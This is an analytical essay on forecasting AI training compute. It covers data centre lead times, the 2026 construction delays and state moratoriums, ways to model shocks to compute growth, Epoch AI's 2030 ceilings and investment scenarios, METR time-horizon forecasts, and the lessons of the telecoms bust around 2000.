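Lead time rises by four to five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion, or about a year per step. Much of that rise comes from the new chip factory. Over the three steps up to the factory upgrade at $30 billion, lead time rises by two years, or eight months per step. Epoch AI's article uses a year in its main estimate and eight months in a later caveat, where it adds that the true figure could be as low as four months.

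Longer lead times slow growth only if investors wait for results. Epoch AI thinks they will, because returns are uncertain and a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors would fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earned, and then decide whether to fund the next. If each tenfold step had to finish before the next began, a lead time of L years would limit growth to a factor of 10^(1/L) a year, which is 3.2x for a two-year lead time and 1.8x for a four-year one.

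Epoch AI applied the model to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that value grew 2.2x a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, or average growth of about 1.5x a year.

The five-year delay is longer than the headline assumption of one year per tenfold increase would produce. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, which would move the date only to about 2032. Most of the five years comes from Epoch AI's further assumption that delays accumulate as compute grows.

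The delay also applies to a developer's whole compute stock. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if developers used more of their compute for training.

Evidence from data centre construction in 2026 supports the claim that large projects take a long time. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Most critical electrical equipment takes over a year to get, and one transformer part takes three to five years.

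Small projects run late too. The developer DataOne planned to build a 50 MW data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took ten or eleven months because some equipment arrived late and installing the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than putting up the building's shell. That was still very fast by industry standards.

The evidence that investors wait is weaker. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that hyperscalers now order transformers and switchgear while still planning a site. Some large manufacturers are booked three to four years ahead, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. Hyperscalers also buy land in several places and quietly drop the sites that don't work out. These practices let them start the next project before they know what the last one will earn.

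But a deposit is a much smaller commitment than a data centre. A company that has paid 10% on a $1 billion order can still cancel and avoid paying the other $900 million. Investors may therefore be ordering early to shorten the wait, while putting off the decision to build.

Spending is a better test, and so far it counts against the model. Epoch AI based its growth rate of 2.2x a year on OpenAI's compute spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI's spending has since grown about 3x a year, and Anthropic's 4x. One year can't disprove a delay that builds up over a decade, but Epoch AI expected the slowdown soon.

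Renting existing chips also lets a developer avoid the wait for construction, though developers can't all do this at once. The computing power that Anthropic gained by renting Colossus 1 would cost roughly $9 billion at H100 prices, and Epoch AI's table lists a lead time of one to three years for an investment of that size.

If investors don't wait for results, several projects can be under way at once, and long lead times no longer limit growth. But the risk is much higher. To grow 2.2x a year with a four-year lead time, a company must commit today to about 23 times its present capacity (2.2⁴), compared with about five times for a two-year lead time. Lead times may therefore matter most after investors lose confidence, when they start waiting for results and each wait is longer than it used to be.

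### Were half of 2026's data centres late?

Analysts at the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30–50% of the US data centre capacity planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled, which they blamed mainly on shortages of power and electrical equipment (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). In spring 2026 several news outlets reported the prediction as fact, saying that nearly half of the planned capacity was already late or cancelled.

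Sightline counted 140 projects with at least 16 GW due to open by the end of 2026, based on developers' announced dates, but found only about 5 GW under construction. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, gives the planned capacity as 12–16 GW. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a project that had not started construction by spring had little chance of opening by December.

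SemiAnalysis replied in June that over the previous six months its own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation, where companies rent space from a developer.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis follow permits, local filings and satellite images, and don't expect a project to open until it has at least some of what it needs, such as land, a source of power and permits. Their forecast puts speculative projects with a 2026 opening date in 2028 or later. When such a project misses its date, Sightline's method counts a delay, but SemiAnalysis doesn't need to revise its forecast.

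The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas but planned to open only 50 MW of it in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates listed the whole 1.2 GW for that year. Anyone using such an estimate would count more than a gigawatt as delayed, even though Cloudburst never planned to open it in 2026.

The two sides also disagree about how much capacity was under construction. Sightline's figure is 5 GW, but Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than that. Satellite images should be able to settle this, but SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset and doesn't disclose its full method.

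A revision of 1% shows that SemiAnalysis's forecast was stable, but its accuracy depends on how much capacity opens by the end of the year. In a later revision, SemiAnalysis itself pushed back the expected opening of 5.8 GW. Sightline's method seems better suited to judging announcements, and SemiAnalysis's to forecasting compute. A forecaster who halved SemiAnalysis's figures because of Sightline's estimate would be subtracting many of the same delays twice.

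Even if half of the world's new AI capacity arrived a year late, the effect on a long-range forecast would be modest. The world's compute would grow 1.75x that year instead of 2.5x and end the year 30% below the forecast. At normal growth, that is a delay of less than five months. Capacity that never arrived, or delays that grew longer every year, would have a more lasting effect.

### When neighbours and regulators object

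A single large site can slip by years. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus in New Mexico with its own gas-fired power plants. They applied for two separate plants, each with emissions just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. The state regulator found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and it ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments.

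In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but need the same new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects delivery in 2029.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that temporary bans on data centres (moratoriums) hardly mattered, because they affected places where almost nobody was building. In Maine, for example, where the governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban in April, developers had planned less than 5 MW. That argument weakened on 14 July, when New York's governor imposed a pause of up to a year on new data centres that need more than 50 MW (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*).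 Projects seeking more than 12 GW, including data centres, were waiting for grid connections in the state.

Texas matters more. In April ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, was assessing connection requests for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centres. SemiAnalysis dismisses 311 GW of the requests as phantom projects, but that still leaves about 100 GW, more than Texas's record demand of about 85 GW.

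On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new large grid connections until the state had audited the projects (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). ERCOT said it could stop only projects that requested at least 75 MW. The pause also excluded sites that generate their own power and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). About 300 large projects could be delayed. In September Abbott partly closed this gap by also halting environmental permits, which many self-powered sites need.

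The halt on environmental permits lasted about two months. In November, after ERCOT finished its audit, the state's environmental regulator resumed normal reviews and approved at least one large project, a $24 billion SpaceX data centre (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The regulator's announcement covered its permits but not grid connections. By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January.

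On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40. Many are narrower than a ban. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a common cap of 25 MW, voter-approval requirements, and pauses as short as 180 days. Some go much further. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Its headline is wrong, because the measures were local. AI shares fell sharply two days after the vote.

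The table separates statutes from governors' orders, which a later governor can usually withdraw. The entries for California, Maryland and Virginia draw on Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* (2026) and Krishnan's *Maryland Joins Virginia in Tightening Data Center Rules With New Accountability Framework* (2026).

| Place | Measure | Legal status in November 2026 |
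|---|---|---|
| California | Seven laws, including environmental review for every data centre project | Statutes, signed on 21 September |
| New York | Pause of up to a year on new data centres above 50 MW | Executive order |
| Texas | Pause on grid connections of 75 MW or more, then on environmental permits | Governor's directives; environmental permits resumed |
| Maryland | State review of projects of 25 MW or more | Executive order, with no statewide moratorium |
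| Virginia | No automatic local approval above 25 MW | Framework announced by the governor |
| Local areas in ten states | Caps, pauses, voter consent and some bans | Voters backed limits in 40 of 41 measures; official certification was still under way after the vote |

No state has passed a law that permanently bans large data centres, though by July legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict them.

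State law often protects projects that already have approval, so the new limits mainly affect capacity for 2028 and later. National Law Review expects approved and operating sites to become more valuable and their rents to rise. That would raise the price of compute for developers who need new space and favour those who already have it.

A local cap of 25 MW would have allowed the cluster that trained GPT-4, but would rule out a single-site run like Grok 3's, which needed about 150 MW. But a frontier developer needs only a few very large sites and can look for them in other states or abroad. Local caps are therefore more likely to move a training run than to prevent it.

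The bank UBS estimates that about 30% of the US capacity additions expected in 2028 could be at risk. Losing all of that capacity would be a bad case, since "at risk" is weaker than a prediction of loss. The United States has between half and three-quarters of the world's AI capacity, so if nobody replaced the lost capacity elsewhere, the world's additions that year would fall by 15–23%. If the world's compute would otherwise have grown 2.5x in 2028, it would end the year about 9–14% below the forecast, a delay of one to two months.

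If the same share were lost every year from 2028 to 2030, the shortfall would reach 25–35%, or four to six months of growth. A long moratorium in Texas could increase the shortfall, because developers would lose many of the big sites that could replace capacity blocked in other states.

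## How do forecasters test a projection against a shock?

A blocked data centre, a memory shortage and a stock-market crash reduce training compute in different ways, but forecasters can compare them by estimating how much later compute would reach a given level. The delay depends heavily on whether the shock removes compute once or slows its growth. It also depends on which input was scarce at the time, because losing some of a plentiful input may make no difference.

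### Level shocks and growth shocks

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year, with rising spending contributing a factor of 2.5 and better price-performance and longer runs together contributing a factor of 1.6. These round numbers are close to what Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

A level shock is a one-off change in the amount of an input, after which growth resumes at the old rate. If a developer loses 40% of its compute and then carries on growing 4x a year:

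delay = ln(1 / 0.6) / ln(4) ≈ 0.37 years, or about four months

The developer stays four months behind for good, but never falls further behind.

A growth shock is a lasting change in the rate at which an input grows. If spending stays flat for two years, compute grows only 1.6x a year:

shortfall = (4 / 1.6)² ≈ 6.3x below trend

delay = ln(6.25) / ln(4) ≈ 1.3 years

If spending then starts growing 2.5x a year again, the delay stays at 1.3 years. If spending growth instead drops permanently from 2.5x to 1.5x a year, compute grows 2.4x a year and its ratio to the trend falls by 40% every year.

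| Shock | Compute after two years, as a share of trend | After five years | Delay in reaching the trend's five-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 40% | 60% | 60% | 4 months |
| Flat spending for two years | 16% | 16% | 1.3 years |
| Spending growth falls to 1.5x for good | 36% | 8% | 2.9 years |

Forecasters can reasonably state the delay from a lasting slowdown in two ways, which give different answers. Five years into the slowdown in the last row, compute is at the level the trend reached 1.8 years earlier. Because compute is now growing more slowly than the trend, it takes another 2.9 years to reach the trend's level for year five.

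The faster spending was growing before a freeze, the further compute falls below trend. Epoch AI has more recently measured growth of 5x a year in training compute and 3.5x a year in its cost. At those rates, two years of flat spending would leave compute 12x below trend, or nearly 1.6 years behind.

In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, each year's shock is a level shock, while a mistaken drift acts like a growth shock.

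So far "spending" has meant the cost of the training run. A freeze in capex takes effect more slowly, because companies keep running the chips they already own. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5x a year, and capex then stays flat for two years while price-performance improves 1.49x a year. The stock would end the freeze 1.9x below trend. The gap would keep widening towards 2.8x even after capex growth resumed, because each later year's purchases would start from a lower base. A forecaster who measured the shortfall at the end of the freeze would therefore underestimate its eventual size.

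### Which input is scarce?

In any period, the compute that developers add is limited by whichever is smaller, what they can pay for or what suppliers can deliver:

compute added = the smaller of (budget / price) and supply

Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units and buyers have the money for 130. If buyers cut their budgets by 20%, they can still pay for 104, so they get the same 100 units as before, but a 40% cut leaves them able to pay for only 78. Similarly, if buyers can afford only 90 units, a new chip factory that raises supply from 100 to 120 doesn't increase purchases at the old price.

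Chips were scarce in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that hyperscalers were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still could not meet demand for compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that in May, demand for tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

A modest cut in planned spending would therefore probably have shortened the queue for chips without leaving any unsold. The 30% rise in the price of chip time gives a rough estimate of how large that cut could have been. If the number of chips were fixed and everyone paid the higher price, a 23% cut in renters' spending (1 − 1/1.3) would return the price to its old level with every chip still in use. The estimate is rough because many developers pay prices they agreed years ago.

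Money could soon become the scarce input instead. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June 2026 the combined capital spending of five hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, further growth in spending would depend more on lenders and shareholders, who can withdraw funding much faster than a chip factory can close.

Excess demand also protects compute from spending cuts only temporarily. TSMC and the memory makers decide how much capacity to build based on the orders they expect, so a cut that doesn't reduce next year's compute could still lead them to postpone a factory due in 2029. A stress test that holds chip supply fixed while spending falls is reasonable for a year or two but too optimistic for 2030.

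### Why shocks arrive together

*AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for compute to leave its trend, but a forecaster should not treat them as separate risks, because one event can push money, chips and power below forecast together. A fall in AI stocks makes it harder for hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI developers alike to raise money. They order fewer chips and postpone data centres, and their suppliers then expand more slowly. Regulation can have a similar effect by making both investors and electricity companies more cautious.

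Treating linked drivers as independent makes a forecast's range too narrow. The earlier calculation from capex to training compute had four factors that were each uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If every pair of factors has a correlation of ρ, then:

typical error = 1.5^√(4 + 12ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 raises the typical error from a factor of 2.2 to 3.6.

Ceilings behave differently because only the lowest one limits training compute. Suppose power and chips each have a 20% chance of falling short of what the trend needs. If the two risks are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one falls short and a 4% chance that both do. If power and chips always fall short together, both chances are 20%. The trend is then more likely to continue, but if it breaks, fixing one shortage will not restore it.

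Some links soften a shock. Developers can train for longer when chips are scarce, and chip sellers can cut prices when customers are short of money. A forecaster who models only the links that worsen a shock will make the projected range too wide.

### Epoch AI's four ceilings

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) tests whether supply could stop the trend. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4x a year would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹. For each of four constraints, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that constraint alone would allow in 2030.

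| Constraint | Estimated for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.05–1.5 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1–10 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5–25 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3–1,000 |
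| Latency | Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15–500 |

The power estimate starts with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI's best guess was that the leading company would get a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for training. One training run could then draw about 8 GW, which is more than the roughly 6 GW that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need after allowing for more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training.

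The chip estimate applies similar shares to the stock of AI chips. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30–100% a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In the middle case, one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Data has the widest range because the ceiling depends on the square of the amount of data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens for each parameter:

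training compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

By this formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. The indexed web has around 500 trillion and might grow 50% by 2030, so text alone would fall slightly short. Epoch AI filled the gap with images and video. It left out data generated by AI models, which could allow much larger runs but would take a lot of compute to produce.

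Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. Training happens in steps, each of which must finish before the next can start, and each step takes longer for larger models, so adding chips eventually stops helping. But even the lowest estimate of this limit is 15 times what the trend requires, so latency hardly matters before 2030.

The gap between each ceiling and the trend shows how large a shock the trend could withstand. In the middle case, developers could lose 78% of the chips, or only a quarter of the power, and still train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore named power as the constraint likely to limit training first, followed by chips.

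Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were "likely" to be possible by 2030, which seems slightly too confident given its own figures. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is the midpoint of its range for the run that power across several sites could support. Unless the estimates are skewed, there is about an even chance that power would fall short, and the other constraints can only make a run of that size less likely. A possible defence is that Epoch AI assumed nobody would build power plants faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, although it thought gas and solar plants could add much more power within three to five years, at about 40% of the cost of the chips they powered.

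Epoch AI allowed for links between drivers. It gave growth in US data centre power a correlation of 0.5 with growth in chip production, reasoning that large investments in one would bring investments in the other. It also gave training time a correlation of 0.5 with both, reasoning that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce. But that correlation should be negative, since training would then be longer when power or chip production grew slowly. As published, the model tends to combine scarce power with short training runs, which makes its range wider than it would be if the correlation matched the stated reasoning.

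The most important input to change since 2024 is the growth trend, which Epoch AI now puts at 5x a year. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so training compute would need to grow only 3.3x a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the level Epoch AI tested, by July 2030. Growth of 5x a year would lead to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. On the 2024 assumptions about efficiency, a run that large would need roughly 48 GW, about as much as Epoch AI later expected all US AI data centres to have in 2030. The level Epoch AI tested now looks easier to reach, but growth of 5x a year looks very hard to sustain until 2030.

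Chip supply has grown about as fast as expected. If production grows 30–100% a year and each year's chips are 44% faster than the last year's, computing power grows 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI also correctly predicted that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production at first, but did not expect the later shortage of logic wafers.

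The least realistic input is probably the share of the world's chips used in one run. The 2024 analysis assumed 26%, but the actual figure is about 2.5%. If the stock grows 2.5x a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029. At today's share, one run would use just under 20 million, almost exactly what Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. At 26%, it could use 200 million. This tenfold difference in share matters more than most plausible disruptions to chip factories.

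The projection also depends on the growth rate chosen. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth in total computing capacity at 3.3x a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. At that rate, the stock at the end of 2029 would be three times as large.

The power estimates have risen. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest known AI data centre, with about 1.1 GW of capacity and computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. That one campus already exceeds the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030.

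The four ceilings don't measure what would happen if investors withdrew. Epoch AI left investment decisions out of scope, but it assumed in both its power and chip estimates that customers would keep ordering and that suppliers would expand to meet that demand.

### Scenarios for investment

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) varies investment. Its interactive tool calculates the compute of the largest run from the cost of the hardware, its price-performance and the length of the run. It then uses the past distribution of compute across notable models to estimate how many will exceed a given threshold. The hardware cost is the purchase price of the whole cluster of chips, servers and networking, which is far more than the cost of the run.

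| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | All notable models in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and investment then levels off. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and builders avoid the usual delays.

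The model counts are a poor measure of the effect of an investment shock, because the scenarios change the number of models as well as the amount invested. By 2030, 10²⁶ FLOP will also be far below the largest training runs in all three scenarios, so most models above that threshold won't depend on record spending. Epoch AI found that its counts were more sensitive to the total number of models, and to how compute is spread among them, than to investment.

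The cost of the largest cluster is more useful here. Price-performance and training time follow the same path in every scenario, so the largest run in the median case uses 6.7 times as much compute as in the conservative case. At the median scenario's growth rate of 4.6x a year, the conservative case is only about 15 months behind. Similarly, the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears in 2028 in the median scenario and in 2029 in the conservative one. The full range of cluster costs, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, is equivalent to only 2.3 years of growth at 4.6x a year.

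Epoch AI also scaled down its scenarios to account for limits on power. The first version had a $300 billion cluster in the median case and a $2 trillion one in the aggressive case, but the models in those scenarios would together have needed more electricity than seemed plausible. The aggressive scenario is still more an outer limit than a forecast, because even after the cuts its training would take about 700 GW at a time when Epoch AI expected the world's AI data centres to have around 100 GW.

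The lower scenario isn't low enough to test a crash. Epoch AI chose a plateau over a downturn because training compute had grown for 15 years and developers had large plans. Those are weak reasons, since plans can change and the 50-year trend before 2012 also broke. A better reason is that a crash doesn't remove chips from data centres. A developer that has already built a $30 billion cluster, or a new owner, can keep using it for record training runs if it can pay the running costs. A plateau may therefore be about right for the largest run, even if spending on new clusters falls to almost nothing.

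The New Carlisle site has already cost about $35 billion. That figure probably includes buildings and electrical equipment, which the tool leaves out, so it isn't directly comparable with the tool's figures. Even so, the conservative scenario for 2030 roughly matches what one developer had in 2026. A forecaster testing a crash today would have to start the plateau from a higher level.

Epoch AI backtested the tool by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of models at four compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 with data only up to 2019. But for this test Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of calculating it from investment, so the backtest supports the method of counting models but provides no evidence about how well the tool handles a change in spending.

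### From a compute slowdown to AI capability

People who use compute forecasts often want to know what AI systems will be able to do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay further increases.

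Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments, which also need compute, and improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the two parts combine into one equation:

growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

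Growth rates here are logarithmic. The first term, ε, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. The ratio λ/β measures how much faster algorithms improve when experimental compute grows faster.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which gives a total of about 0.89. If compute grows 4x a year, the time horizon should grow 3.4x a year, or double every 6.8 months, which is very close to the seven months METR measured. If the growth rate of compute halves, from 4x to 2x a year, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

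To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from compute. A single value of ε explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model was trained. Gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

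The slowdown scenario is based on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Its assumptions are that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 continues at the rate projected for 2029–2030. In this scenario, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
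|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if ε falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Going from a time horizon of one working week to one working month takes about two doublings, since a working month is about four times as long. Those two doublings add two years of delay, so each takes about a year longer than before. This is approximate because the published delays appear to be in whole years.

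OpenAI's plans so far fit the first part of the path. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. It also expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, a little slower than before. The slowdown that causes the delays has not happened yet and is only one company's projection.

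The model treats spending as given, but spending may depend on progress. If AI systems improve more slowly, developers may earn less than investors expected, and investors may then fund less compute, which would lengthen the delays. Adding researchers to the model makes less difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if staff numbers kept growing, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

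Faster progress since 2024 is a more serious challenge. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown 6.9x a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the more recent pace at about 10x a year. With a factor of 0.89, compute would have to grow almost 9x a year to produce growth of 6.9x. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025, and its compute for research and training probably grew more slowly, because a rising share went to serving customers.

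*METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting problems and getting feedback. Developers could increase this part of training quickly because it had started small. Once it takes up a large share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, and the article predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If so, Whitfill and colleagues' equation could still describe the long run, and the recent speed-up would be a one-off gain.

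Some of the speed-up may also be measurement error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the ends of that interval are 16 months of progress apart. It is hard to tell how good the best models are because METR has too few tasks that they can't do.

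Another possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

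This finding conflicts with the assumption that research effort hardly limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model stops applying if AI systems can improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more compute. Even then, compute would still matter, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

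If the faster trend holds, models would reach one-month tasks in 2027, before a slowdown in 2028 could delay them. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from the 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. At 131 days per doubling, a model would reach one-month tasks around the middle of 2027, or around the end of that year starting from 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. In either case the four-year delay would disappear, although the slowdown would still delay longer tasks and higher success rates.

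However, benchmark tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. These data cover only four months at one company. But if real work lags this far behind benchmarks, AI systems may not handle month-long projects until after 2028, and a slowdown in compute would then delay that milestone by years.

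## What did earlier investment busts do to capacity forecasts?

AI investment has never collapsed at near its present scale, so there is no direct evidence of how a bust would affect training compute. The closest evidence comes from other industries where forecasters expected very fast growth, particularly telecoms, electricity and chip-making.

### Telecoms around 2000

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of bandwidth use in the 1990s, traces the figure to UUNET, then one of the largest internet carriers. Doubling that fast means growing about 12.5x a year, almost the same rate that OpenAI later found in training compute.

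Internet traffic grew roughly 11x a year in 1995 and 1996, but only doubled in 1997 and again in 1998. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found that it was still about doubling every year at the end of 2000. His range was wide, 1.7x to 2.5x a year, because most carriers kept their traffic figures private and he had to infer much of the trend.

Odlyzko showed that the popular claim was impossible. At the end of 1994 the main long-distance links of the US internet carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that traffic by almost 17 million, which is 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

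The error for a forecast from the start of 1997 to the end of 2000 is easy to calculate:

forecast growth = 2^(4 × 365/100) ≈ 25,000x

actual growth ≈ 2⁴ = 16x

The forecast would have been about 1,600 times too high, an error of 3.2 orders of magnitude, or between 2.8 and 3.5 given Odlyzko's range for actual growth. As with OpenAI's trend, almost all of the error comes from extrapolating a short burst of growth.

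Companies used exaggerated figures for traffic growth to justify building fibre networks. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, which owned a large fibre network, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so US fibre supply couldn't meet demand within the next few years. The growth myth was only one cause of the boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006) also points to the prospect of deregulation, and reports that US telecoms investment rose sharply from the mid-1990s to a peak in 2000.

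Capacity grew faster than traffic even where traffic was growing quickly. On the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. The share of the link's capacity in use therefore fell to about a fifth of its starting level. Some of the spare capacity was useful, because data arrive faster on a link that isn't full. But extra capacity created little extra use. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its old growth rate.

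It is less clear how much surplus fibre US carriers physically built. Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004) separated the routes carriers owned from those they swapped or leased, and concluded that expansion was excessive only in the swaps and leases. Adding up carriers' advertised networks would therefore have counted some fibre several times, a mistake just as easy to make with AI capex.

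Noam (2006) reports that the telecoms industry had accumulated over $1 trillion in debt worldwide, that capital investment dropped by half, and that the industry stabilised only in 2004, four years after US investment peaked. Traffic kept growing throughout the bust. Odlyzko described it as "growing vigorously" in his 2002 slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. Traffic is still growing, but far more slowly. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) found that average traffic through internet exchange points, where networks hand data to each other, rose 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024.

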